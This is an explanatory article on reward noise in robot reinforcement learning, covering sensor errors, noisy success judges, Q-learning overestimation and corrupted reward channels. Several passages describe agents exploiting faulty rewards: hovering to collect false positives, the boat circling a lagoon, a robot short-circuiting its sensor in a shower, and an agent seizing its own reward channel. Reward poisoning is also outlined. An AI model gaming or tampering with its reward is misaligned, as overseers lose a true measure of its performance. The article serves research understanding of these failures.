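# Reward noise from sensors and adversaries in reinforcement learning on real robots and complex tasks

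## How a reward reaches a learning robot

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts comes to choose actions that bring more reward. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, language models and robots.

In a simulator the reward can be exact, because the software stores the position of every object. On a real robot, a sensor, a program or a person has to detect what happened, and any of them can be wrong. Reward noise is any difference between the reward the agent receives and the one an error-free measurement of the outcome would have produced. It may come from a dirty lens or from deliberate tampering. The agent usually has nothing to check the reward against, so it learns from a wrong reward as readily as from a correct one.

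A robot arm learning to push a plug into a socket shows how this happens. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019) trained a real arm on three kinds of connector and found that errors as small as one millimetre could make it fail consistently. Friction makes the task harder, since the arm must also push hard enough once the plug touches the socket.

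### The learning problem

At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, which includes the position of the gripper, the force at the wrist and perhaps a camera image. It then takes an action, here a small movement of the gripper. The policy is the rule that picks an action for each state, and the agent learns by changing the policy. In the simplest version of the task, the reward is 1 when the plug is fully in and 0 at every other step.

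The agent does not try to maximise the next reward but the return, which is the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third action is worth 0.81 at the start, and one that arrives on the sixth is worth 0.59, so the agent favours quick success. A value function gives the return the agent can expect from a state. A related function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

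Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps an estimate of Q and corrects it after every action:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[ **r** + γ·max Q(s′, b) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over all actions b available there, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The reward appears only as the r in the bracket. The other term there is the agent's earlier estimate, so r is the only new evidence about whether the task is going well. An error in r enters Q(s, a) directly, and on later attempts it spreads through the maximum to the estimates for the states that lead to s. One false success at the end of an attempt can therefore raise the estimates for all the actions that led to it.

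Real arms move continuously, and finding the movement with the highest Q among infinitely many is hard, so most robot systems train a second network to choose the action. The training target for Q still includes the reward. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system used for memory cards, solid-state drives and USB plugs. In HIL-SERL, the target is r plus the discounted value of what comes next.

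### The reward channel

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) introduced the usual terms for this problem. It distinguishes the true reward, which the outcome deserves, from the observed reward, which the learning algorithm receives. In its model, a corruption function, which can differ from state to state, converts the true reward into the observed one. The reward channel is everything physical and digital that carries out this conversion, and in the plug example it has several stages.

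The reward starts from a physical fact, which is whether the plug is fully in the socket. Schoettler and colleagues had to replace their USB adapter from time to time because wear made it smoother and easier to insert. Wear like this, or a saboteur swapping in a loose socket, changes the task but is not reward noise, because a reward of 1 for a fully inserted plug is still correct.

A reward can also come from a sensor reading. In one experiment, Schoettler and colleagues gave the arm a reward of 1 when the cable was live and transmitting, which they call the exact true reward for connecting a cable. This signal is hard to improve on, though a dirty contact could still keep a good insertion from being detected, and a bit of wire across the terminals would register as an insertion. They could detect the connection automatically for only one of the three connectors, the USB plug. Where they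 used force readings instead, they recalibrated the sensor before each attempt to remove its bias. Other laboratories add instruments just for the reward. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) lists motion sensors on door handles, motion-capture markers and scales under the objects, most of them available only during training.

A raw sensor reading seldom shows whether the robot succeeded, so something has to turn it into an estimate or a verdict. The simplest estimate infers the plug's position from the arm's. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training real robots, allows this for inserting a circuit board, assuming that the gripper holds the part rigidly. If the part slips two millimetres between the fingers, the reward is wrong even though the reading of the arm's position is correct. The alternative is a classifier,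 a small trained network that labels camera images as success or failure. For HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues typically trained one on 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples, about five minutes' work, and generally reached more than 95% accuracy on test data. They collected extra examples where the classifier mistook failures for successes or the reverse. An attacker at this stage could add mislabelled images to the small training set.

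A person can also judge the robot's attempts, and this remains common in current work on insertion. In *RL Token* (2026), Xu, Springenberg and colleagues had robots practise plugging in chargers and Ethernet cables while a human supervisor labelled each episode (one attempt at the task) as a success or failure when it ended. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also relies on manually annotated rewards. People spot things a wrist camera misses, but they get tired and hit the wrong key, and Everitt and colleagues point out that they can be deceived.

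A formula then converts the verdict into a number. In *Efficient Skill Acquisition for Complex Manipulation Tasks in Obstructed Environments* (2023), the agent receives 1 when the end of the arm is within 0.8 centimetres of its target for a VGA connector, or within 1 centimetre for other insertions. Whether this guarantees that the plug is seated depends on the depth of the socket and on the grip, which the formula leaves out. Schoettler and colleagues tried a formula that uses both position and force. It normally penalises pressing, but rewards it once a distance measurement indicates that the plug is in. A single measurement that wrongly indicated this would turn the penalty into a reward. This step is perhaps the easiest one for an intruder to attack, since changing one tolerance in a settings file is enough to corrupt the reward.

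A reward formula can also go wrong when every sensor works and nobody has tampered with anything. In another experiment, Schoettler and colleagues computed the reward from the pixel difference between the current 32-by-32 greyscale camera image and a picture of the finished insertion. With standard reinforcement learning, the arm sometimes learned to move down in front of the socket or behind it, which presumably looks much like progress in a flat, coarse image.

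Researchers use such formulas instead of a plain 1 or 0 mostly because they speed up learning. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) let a human operator judge success at plug insertion but added a second reward at every step, equal to the rise or fall in a trained model's estimate of progress. In a single run of each, the arm reached ten successes in a row after 15 minutes with the extra reward and about 45 without it. The model is also another possible source of error in the reward. Nie and colleagues warn that a model trained only on the steady progress of good demonstrations may reward an action that sets the task back, and they built theirs to reduce that risk.

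Most systems then store the observed reward in a replay buffer, together with the state, action and next state. Because robot time is scarce, they train on each stored experience repeatedly, so they also reuse any wrong reward. In SERL, the robot, the program that chooses actions and the program that learns run as three parallel processes. In any such arrangement, a timing fault could attach a reward to the wrong step. Anyone who can write to the buffer can also change stored rewards without access to the robot.

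A bug or an intruder could also alter r at the last step, the learning update, while the logs from every earlier step looked normal. But a bad value estimate does not prove that the reward was wrong. Luo and colleagues caution that HIL-SERL will overestimate values early in training if the human operator keeps taking over for long stretches that end in success, which can happen even when every reward is correct.

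### Reward noise and observation noise

Reward noise is easy to confuse with observation noise, which corrupts the state the agent acts on. In the model of observation noise in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the agent chooses its action from ν(s), an altered version of the true state s, but the environment still transitions from s. The paper's example is a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS position and drives into a wall. The rewards in this model are correct. *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (2025) models both errors, with one noise term in the equation for the agent's observation and another in the equation for its reward.

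The two terms describe separate faults, but a single camera can produce both. HIL-SERL, for example, can feed images from the same wrist camera to the policy and the success classifier. Suppose the plug-inserting arm can either press down hastily on its third action and jam the plug on the rim of the socket, or align the plug first and seat it on its sixth. Either press ends the attempt. The true reward is 0 for jamming the plug and 1 for seating it, so with γ = 0.9 the hasty route is worth 0 at the start and the careful route is worth 0.59.

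If grease smears the lens, a jammed plug looks the same as a seated one. This observation noise deprives the policy of some of the detail it needs for alignment, so a few careful attempts miss. The classifier uses the same blurred picture and gives a reward of 1 for jamming the plug, which is reward noise. The hasty route is now worth 0.81, which is more than the careful route is worth even if every careful attempt still succeeds and earns its full reward, because the hasty route's reward comes sooner.

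When a technician cleans the lens, the observation noise ends with the next frame, but the learned value of 0.81 doesn't change. If training is over, the arm will keep jamming plugs even though the camera's view is clear. A network that works from images may behave a little differently on clean ones, but cleaning the lens gives it no signal that jamming was a failure. If the grease had got on the lens only after training, wiping it off would have fixed the problem.

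Further training with correct rewards repairs the policy, but only after more jams. With a learning rate of 0.1, each correctly scored jam cuts the estimate for the hasty press by a tenth, so the arm must jam at least four more times before the careful route has the higher estimate. A replay buffer slows recovery. If it holds 100 jams scored as successes and the learner samples all its records of that press equally, the estimate moves towards their average, and it takes 38 correctly scored jams for the careful route to come out ahead. Deleting or rescoring the old records would be quicker, if someone knows which ones are wrong.

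It is safer to separate the two problems by which signal the error enters, the state or the reward. Some researchers separate them by time instead. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) contrasts attacks that alter rewards during training with attacks on a trained agent. This works as a rule of thumb, but *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), a survey, notes that researchers have also widely studied attacks on observations during training, and these can have lasting effects too.

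### Three sources of reward noise

Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, classify reward noise by source. Inherent noise comes from physical measurement conditions, such as temperature and lighting, that affect a robot's sensors. Application-specific noise comes from how a particular task produces its rewards, and their example is human instructors who give an agent very different feedback. Instructors could easily disagree about whether an insertion task succeeded. When Nie and colleagues trained an arm to insert memory modules, they counted a module as inserted even if the retaining clips had not engaged. An operator used to assembling computers might well call that a failure.

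The third source is adversarial noise. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), which Wang and colleagues cite as an example, describes attacks on observations rather than rewards. Small changes to the images that game-playing policies received degraded their play after training had finished. Wang and colleagues draw this distinction themselves when they complain that earlier work on robustness dealt mainly with noisy images instead of noisy rewards. Adversarial reward noise is still a valid category, since it would include an adversary who manipulates sensors to reverse the reward, which they also mention, and reward poisoning, the deliberate alteration of rewards during training.

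The list also has no clear place for a reward formula that measures the wrong thing. This was the problem with the arm that moved down in front of the socket, which had working sensors, no conflicting instructors and no adversary. Calling this application-specific noise stretches the term. In a single update, a reward of 1 for a jammed plug changes Q by the same amount whether it came from grease, a lenient operator or an edited file. It matters more to the learner whether such errors cancel out over repeated visits to the same situation or keep shifting Q in the same direction.

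## Random error, bias and state-dependent corruption

Imagine that a robot repeats the same action in the same situation thousands of times, while someone records both the true and the observed reward. Call the average difference between the two b(s, a), for action a in state s. More repetition will not shrink it. Each observed reward then splits into

observed reward = true reward + b(s, a) + fluctuation

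Random error is the fluctuation, which averages to zero. Bias is any nonzero value of b. State-dependent corruption is bias that differs between situations, so the agent can find the situations where its reward is too high and keep returning to them. One distance sensor above a socket could produce all three. It might jitter by half a millimetre either way, read one millimetre too close everywhere, and read five millimetres too close whenever the gripper is over a shiny screw.

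### Random error

Random error averages out, so its main cost is extra attempts. Suppose a robot is comparing two ways of gripping a plug, whose true average rewards differ by Δ. The observed rewards for each grip scatter around their average with standard deviation σ, partly because outcomes vary and partly because the sensor is noisy. The average of n rewards has a standard deviation of σ/√n, and the difference between two such averages has one of σ·√(2/n). For the better grip to come out ahead 95% of the time, Δ must be about 1.645 times that figure, which gives

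n ≈ 5.4·σ²/Δ²

attempts with each grip. If the true averages are 0.6 and 0.5 and σ is 0.5, that is about 135 attempts per grip, or four and a half hours in all at one attempt a minute. Doubling σ quadruples the time, and so does halving Δ.

Even a more efficient test needs samples in proportion to σ²/Δ². For Gaussian noise, *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) gives the number as roughly 8σ²/Δ²·log(1/δ) for a test whose sample size is fixed in advance, where δ is a small acceptable probability of choosing wrongly. A test that stops once the evidence is clear needs about a quarter as many samples if the experimenter already knows both averages and only has to find out which action has which. That advantage disappears when the averages are unknown, as they are for a robot.

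The learning algorithm also has to average rewards. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, the value estimate for an action that ends the episode stays about as noisy as an average of 19 rewards, no matter how long training lasts. Replaying stored experience is no substitute for new attempts, because a stored reward contains the same error each time it is replayed.

Q-learning also turns some random error into bias, because its update uses the highest of several estimates, which favours actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is −1 only when both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 1, so its average is 0.5.

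*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves a general version. Suppose m actions in a state have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero but are not all zero. At least one error must then be positive, so the highest estimate is too high. If the mean squared error is C, the excess is at least √(C/(m − 1)). The paper also cites a 1993 result by Thrun and Schwartz that errors distributed uniformly between −ε and ε raise the learning target by up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), which is a third of γε with two actions and 82% with ten.

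If every value were too high by the same amount, the ranking of actions would survive and no harm would follow. The trouble comes when some parts of the task are noisier than others. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, analyse a choice between two sides, each leading to a further choice among k actions with noisy rewards. After N tries of every action, the best-looking action on a side appears better than it is by an average of at least

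σ·√(log k) / √(π·log 2·N)

before discounting. With σ = 1, ten actions and 100 tries of each, this comes to 0.10. So if every action on the noisy side is truly worth −0.02 and the other side offers a steady 0.05, the noisy side looks worth at least 0.08 on average, and the agent will tend to choose it. More tries do correct the mistake, but halving the overestimate takes four times as many. Döring and colleagues remark that Q-learning's convergence often becomes visible only after millions of updates, and a robot arm can't make millions of attempts.

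Double Q-learning reduces overestimation by choosing the action with one set of estimates and valuing it with another. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the version most common with neural networks as a partial fix, and Döring and colleagues point out that the method sometimes badly underestimates values instead. Inflated values are also not a reliable sign of a noisy reward. Van Hasselt and colleagues found them in Atari games with no randomness, where the network's own errors were enough to cause them, and in some games the scores dropped as the overestimates appeared.

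### Bias in a pass-or-fail reward

When the reward is only ever 1 or 0, a judge can score a failure too high or a success too low, but never the reverse. Its errors in a given situation therefore cancel only by coincidence, when false passes happen to balance false rejections. The false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that a failure earns a 1, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the probability that a success earns a 0. For a judge with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, the confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each observed reward for each true one, looks like this:

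| | Observed 0 | Observed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True 0 (failure) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| True 1 (success) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A failure earns FPR on average, and a success earns 1 − FNR. Writing r for the true reward, a single formula covers both cases:

E[observed | true r] = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR)·r = FPR + J·r

The formula gives FPR when r = 0 and 1 − FNR when r = 1. For this judge it is 0.1 + 0.7r. The factor J = 1 − FPR − FNR is called Youden's J. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1950 paper by Youden and uses it to predict whether a language model improves or deteriorates in training. A perfect judge has J = 1. When J = 0, the judge passes failures as often as successes, so its verdicts carry no information. When J is negative, it passes failures more often than successes, and anyone who knew this could make J positive by reversing every verdict.

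J is a better measure of a reward channel than accuracy, because accuracy depends on the ratio of failures to successes. HIL-SERL's success classifier is usually trained on five failures for each success. On that mix, a classifier that rejected everything would be 83% accurate but have a J of 0.

A low J also slows learning. Suppose the two grips succeed in 60% and 50% of attempts. The judge above gives them average rewards of 0.52 and 0.45, so the difference shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07 while the scatter stays almost the same. Telling the grips apart then takes about 275 attempts with each instead of 135. The number of attempts grows by a factor of roughly 1/J². The same factor appears in the bound that Wang and colleagues prove for Q-learning with surrogate rewards, which correct for known error rates.

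The literature on automatic checkers uses the word "random" more loosely. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls noise random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on the question and the answer. The judge above is random by this definition, yet it has a bias of +0.1 on every failure and −0.2 on every success. Because the bias is the same for every failure, it gives the agent no reason to prefer one failure to another, but it can encourage the agent to keep failing for a long time.

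### When idling pays

One perturbation that preserves the best policy, according to *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025), multiplies the average reward by a positive number and adds a constant. A judge with fixed error rates and a positive J does this. But *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that the effect of the constant depends on episode length. If every possible course of events from a given state lasts equally long, the constant adds the same amount to each and their ranking stays the same. If the agent's behaviour determines how long the episode lasts, the constant can change which policy is best.

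Suppose the judge checks the plug after every step, and only a real insertion ends the episode. A robot that inserts the plug at once receives one verdict, worth 0.8 on average. A robot that hovers above the socket for 20 steps receives 20 verdicts, each worth 0.1 on average, for an undiscounted total of 2.0. The true rewards are 1 for inserting and 0 for hovering. A robot that can track a 20-step limit could average 2.7 by hovering for 19 steps and inserting the plug on the last.

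Discounting weakens the incentive without necessarily removing it. Finishing now is worth 1 − FNR, and waiting one step before finishing is worth FPR + γ·(1 − FNR). Waiting is therefore better whenever

FPR > (1 − γ)·(1 − FNR)

and since the same comparison comes up again at the next step, the robot never finishes. With γ = 0.9 and the judge's FNR of 0.2, any false positive rate above 8% is enough. With γ = 0.99, the threshold falls to 0.8%. A judge that looks excellent on a test set could easily miss that mark.

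The rule for ending an episode matters as much as the error rates. If the episode ends the first time the judge reports success, a robot that hovers can earn at most one false reward, and it has a 0.88 probability of earning it within 20 steps. A robot that inserts the plug and holds still is almost certain to be rewarded, because the judge checks again after each missed success. Inserting the plug therefore becomes the better policy, though some failures will still be recorded as successes. These calculations assume that the judge's errors are independent across steps, which would not hold if a smear on the lens caused the same error each time.

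Researchers have seen the effect of a constant offset in imitation learning, where the reward comes from a network trained to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's. In one common version, this reward can never be negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes how this encourages agents to move in loops near the expert's path, collecting reward without attempting the task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that agents with positive rewards failed to learn the task in every environment tested, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Rewards that were always negative gave agents an incentive to end episodes early. They worked better where completing the task was the only way to end an episode, but where there were other ways, agents stopped sooner and succeeded less often. A faulty judge that adds a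 constant to every reward can create the same incentives, although the sign of the reward in these studies was a design choice.

### Corruption that depends on the state

Real judges tend to make errors in particular situations. Suppose a judge is right everywhere except at one of 100 failed plug positions, where glare makes it report success every time. While the robot tries all these positions equally often, the judge has a false positive rate of 1% and, if it never misses a success, a J of 0.99. Reaching the position with glare is easier than inserting the plug, so the robot learns to go there, and the false positive rate on its attempts rises towards 100% even though the judge hasn't changed.

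The initial error rate can be a poor guide to how well a model will learn, as an experiment by Egashira and colleagues shows. They trained language models to do sums, using a checker that also accepted wrong answers close enough to the right one, much as a robot's reward may accept a plug positioned within some tolerance. By about step 50 nearly every answer passed, and learning stalled below the level reached with an exact checker. They then allowed errors on only one side of the right answer, either above or below it. The checker accepted fewer wrong answers, yet the models ended up worse, perhaps because the reward pushed them steadily towards guessing too high or too low. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of automatic checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly conclude that whether the learner can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

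Everitt and colleagues built their theory around errors of this kind. A Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task, lists the states, actions, rewards and the probability of moving from one state to another under each action. Their corrupt reward Markov decision process adds a corruption function, C. When the true reward in state s is R(s), a number between 0 and 1, the agent observes C(s, R(s)).

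"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The corruption function C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged in rooms where the sensor works. Because C is fixed, the shower yields the same wrong reward on every visit, so repeated visits are no more informative than the first.

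They measure failure by regret, the total true reward the best policy for this world would have collected minus the total the agent collected. Since nobody knows in advance which world the agent will face, they use its highest regret over a class of possible worlds.

A small simulated grid had one to four goal squares with a true reward of 0.9 and one corrupt square with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. After a million steps with a single goal square, Q-learning had an average observed reward of 0.923 and an average true reward of 0.0085. The agent had access only to the observed reward, and by that measure training had gone well. Adding more goal squares hardly helped.

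### The No Free Lunch theorem

Could a cleverer agent avoid the corrupt square? Everitt and colleagues prove that none can do so reliably unless it knows something about the corruption in advance. Their proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which good and bad change places. For the house robot, a pair might look like this:

| | Observed reward | True reward, world A | True reward, mirror world B |
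|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The robot observes the same rewards in worlds A and B. In world A, the shower's reward is false and the robot can earn true reward only by baking cakes in the kitchen. In world B, the shower's reward is true and the kitchen's is false. If the robot spends ten steps in the shower, it earns a true reward of 0 in world A, where it could have earned 10. It loses the same amount in world B if it spends them in the kitchen. If it splits the time evenly, it loses 5 in either world, and no strategy has a smaller worst-case loss.

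The general proof follows the same pattern:

1. Take any world with true reward R(s) and corruption function C(s, r). Its mirror image has the true reward 1 − R(s) and the corruption function C(s, 1 − r).
2. The observed reward in the mirror world is C(s, 1 − (1 − R(s))), which equals C(s, R(s)), the same as in the original. The agent therefore behaves in the same way in both.
3. At every step, the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. If the agent collects a total of G over t steps in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror world.
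4. Let M be the highest total that any policy could collect in the original, and m the lowest. The agent's regret there is M − G. In the mirror world the highest possible total is t − m, so its regret is (t − m) − (t − G), or G − m.
5. The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them is at least half of M − m. But M − m is the regret of the worst possible policy in the original world.

Applying this to the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem that any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

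The theorem depends on allowing every conceivable corruption function. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising for that reason, since the observed reward then need not have any connection to the true one. Even a modest assumption can exclude the mirror world. There, a judge with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2 becomes one that passes 80% of failures and rejects 90% of successes, which gives it a J of −0.7. An engineer who knows only that a judge has the same error rates everywhere and does better than a coin toss can therefore rule out the mirror world. Wang and colleagues could prove that learning succeeds without contradicting the theorem essentially because they assumed a fixed confusion matrix that does not vary with the state.

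An adversary can prevent an agent from learning the correct Q-values even when most rewards are uncorrupted. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) considers noisy rewards, a fraction ε of which an adversary corrupts. The proof constructs two worlds whose observed rewards are indistinguishable but whose correct Q-values differ by an amount proportional to σ·√ε/(1 − γ). The noise helps disguise the corrupted rewards. Without it, the agent could recover the true reward by taking the median over repeated visits, since the uncorrupted rewards would all be equal and would outnumber the corrupted ones.

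### Agents that allow for corruption

A natural response is to build an agent that treats the observed reward as evidence, not as the goal. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each possible world and revises it with each observation. Everitt and colleagues compared a Bayesian agent that maximises its expected observed reward with one that maximises its expected true reward. The second would avoid the shower if it concluded that the shower's reward was probably false.

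They made the task easier by assuming that only a limited number of states could be corrupt, that the agent could reach any state and stay there, and that many states had a high true reward. They still found classes of worlds in which two corrupt states were enough to give both agents nearly the highest possible regret.

Suppose there are 100 states in which corruption is possible, with observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The agent visits them all and settles in the one that seems best, say the one with an observed reward of 1. Now consider another world with the same observed rewards, in which that state has a true reward of 0.01 and the state with an observed reward of 0.01 has a true reward of 1. Only these two states are corrupt, and because their values are swapped, the world has as many good states as before. The agent observes the same rewards, so it makes the same choice.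 It earns 0.01 per step when it could earn 1, so its regret is 0.99 per step for as long as it runs. With n such states, the regret per step is 1 − 1/n.

Distrusting perfect scores does not solve the problem. The agent might settle in the state with an observed reward of 0.9 instead, but in some possible world that state is one of the corrupt ones.

This is a worst case, so it gives little indication of how often such agents would fail. If the two corrupt states were placed at random among the 100, the agent's preferred state would be corrupt only 2% of the time. But random placement is a poor model of the shower, because a fault that produces the maximum reward leads an agent looking for high rewards to the corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues observe that in all their examples the corrupt states are precisely the ones the agent prefers.

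The agent learns about the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so nothing it observes elsewhere can contradict the reading. Decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn the reward of one state while it is in another, can provide the evidence needed to check that reading.

### Faulty measurements and badly specified rewards

The short-circuited sensor gives a faulty measurement, but in another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, taken from Amodei and Clark, the designers specified the wrong reward. An agent in a boat racing game circled in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets, and lost every race. The game counted the targets correctly, but circling scored about 20% more than winning. In a third example, an intelligent agent takes over its own reward channel and gives itself the maximum reward.

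The formalism treats all of these alike because C specifies only which reward the agent observes for each true one. If two causes produce the same C, the agent receives the same rewards, learns the same behaviour and has the same regret. The negative results therefore hold regardless of how the reward was corrupted. The need to cover all these causes also explains why Everitt and colleagues decided against assuming that observed and true rewards differ by at most a small amount. In the shower and lagoon examples, the observed reward is high and the true reward is close to zero.

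The cause still matters to an engineer. A better instrument could correct a faulty measurement, but correcting a badly specified reward requires someone to decide first what the true reward is. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether the boat's true reward should depend on its finishing position or its time. Gupta and Joshi raise the same issue for mathematics, where a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning is a success if only the answer counts and a false positive if the reasoning counts too. The repairs also differ. A second sensor outside the shower could reveal the short circuit, but a second target counter on the boat would give the same count as the first.

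## Errors that begin in a robot's sensors

A second sensor helps only if it errs under different conditions from the first, which depends on the physics of each. Schenck and Fox (2016), in *Guided Policy Search with Delayed Sensor Measurements*, trained a two-armed robot to pour a set amount of water into a bowl on a scale. The scale reads to a tenth of a gram, and the trained robot came within 10 grams of its target, so rounding hardly mattered. But the scale's built-in filter delays each reading by roughly 0.5 to 1 second. If water flows at 20 grams per second, the bowl holds 10 to 20 grams more than the display shows.

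### How each sensor goes wrong

Joint encoders measure the angle of each joint, and software calculates the gripper's position from those angles and the lengths of the arm's segments. An encoder that divides a full turn into 4,096 steps cannot distinguish angles less than 0.09° apart, which corresponds to 1.2 millimetres at the end of an 80-centimetre reach. This rounding error varies as the arm moves, so much of it averages out. Bending causes a worse error. If the encoder is on the motor's side of the gears and the arm presses a plug against the rim of a socket, the motor turns slightly further than the arm, and the calculated position is lower than the real one. This corrupts a reward for depth in a state-dependent way, making it too high when the robot pushes hard without moving the plug deeper.

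An inertial unit contains gyroscopes, which measure how fast something is turning, and accelerometers. Software adds up the turning rate over time to get an angle, so any constant error in the rate accumulates too. An error of 0.01° per second, which a small change in temperature can cause, grows to 6° after ten minutes. The accelerometers can correct this drift on a lever handle, because they sense the direction of gravity and the handle turns about a horizontal axis. They can't correct it on the door itself, because a door swings about a vertical axis and gravity pulls the same way whether it is open or shut. *Learning to Compose Hierarchical Object-Centric Controllers for Robotic Manipulation* (2020) uses a door-opening reward with a large bonus for turning the handle to within 5° of its target, a tolerance that a 6° drift would exceed. Resetting the angle to zero whenever the door is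 shut keeps the drift small.

Force sensors measure the slight bending of a metal element, and changes in temperature shift their zero point. The weight of the gripper also loads the sensor, by an amount that depends on the gripper's angle. The effect of such an offset depends on the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025) describes a simulated pushing task in which one reward term takes effect at a force of 50 newtons and another at a touch of 0.1 newton. On a real robot, an offset of 0.1 newton, about the weight of 10 grams, would barely affect the first term but could trigger the second at every step, even when the robot is touching nothing. Schenck and Fox did without the torque sensors in their robot's joints because they found them unreliable.

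Their scale may also have an error besides the delay, because falling water pushes on the bowl as it lands. A stream of 20 grams per second that drops 20 centimetres adds about 4 grams to the reading until the pouring stops.

Motion-capture systems use several cameras to locate markers on an object. They can be very precise until something blocks the view, which tends to happen in the same poses each time. A gripper that closes around a marked object may hide the marker on every successful grasp. The software might then repeat the last position or substitute a default value. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) simulated both faults in an agent's observation sensors, and both significantly reduced its final performance. If the reward also came from these readings and the recorded position froze near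 the goal, the agent would keep earning reward after the object had fallen.

A stereo depth camera calculates distance from how far an object shifts between two images. For a given error in the shift, the error in distance grows with the square of the distance, so an object twice as far away has four times the error. Glass and polished metal cause larger errors, because the two lenses may capture different reflections or whatever is behind the glass. A program that finds an object by its colour can lose it when the sun comes out, or when someone deliberately shines a lamp on it. These errors last as long as the lighting does, so a hundred attempts in one afternoon may all share the same bias. Models that judge success directly from images are affected by the same errors and also make errors of their own.

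### Small errors near a threshold

The formula that turns a reading into a reward can greatly increase or reduce the effect of a sensor error. The door-opening reward adds 100 once the handle is within 5° of its target but subtracts only 0.001 per unit of contact force. A force reading that is 10 newtons too high therefore lowers the reward by at most 0.01, while an angle error of a fraction of a degree near the 5° threshold can change it by 100.

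Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 whenever its sensor measures the gripper as less than 10 millimetres from the target. The sensor's random error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres. The last column shows what happens if the sensor also underestimates the distance by 2 millimetres.

| True distance | True reward | Chance of a reward, random error only | Chance of a reward, reading 2 mm too close |
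|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 1 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 9 mm | 1 | 69% | 93% |
| 11 mm | 0 | 31% | 69% |
| 13 mm | 0 | 7% | 31% |
| 15 mm | 0 | 0.6% | 7% |

In the third column, the threshold turns random error that averages to zero in the distance reading into bias in the reward. At 11 millimetres, the true reward is 0 but the observed reward averages 0.31. The sensor's false positive rate also varies with distance, from 31% just outside the boundary to 0.6% a few millimetres further out, so a correction that assumes one fixed confusion matrix would be wrong at both distances.

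Training can lead the robot to the boundary between success and failure, where the errors are most common. Lin and colleagues observed this in a simulated reaching task with a tolerance of 5 centimetres. A policy trained on the ordinary threshold reward stopped improving once it came within that distance, because getting closer earned no more reward. A policy rewarded only for matching the goal exactly kept getting closer. If a real robot stopped where the first policy did, sensor noise would largely determine whether it was counted as successful.

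A gripper that hovers just outside the boundary can be falsely rewarded at each check, like the robot that hovered above the socket. Averaging 16 readings before each check cuts the random error to half a millimetre and the false positive rate at 11 millimetres from 31% to 2%. But with the sensor that reads 2 millimetres too close, the same averaging raises the false positive rate at that distance from 69% to 98%, because it reduces the random errors that sometimes offset the bias. Recalibrating that sensor or using a stricter threshold would help, though a stricter threshold would also reject more real successes.

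### Rewarding movement

Some rewards depend on the change between two readings. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) describe a four-legged robot that learns to walk from scratch in about an hour. An overhead webcam tracks printed markers on the robot and the ground, and the reward is the distance the robot has moved in the required direction since the previous step. Subtracting one position from the other removes any constant error, such as a misplaced origin, but increases random error because the difference contains the errors of both readings.

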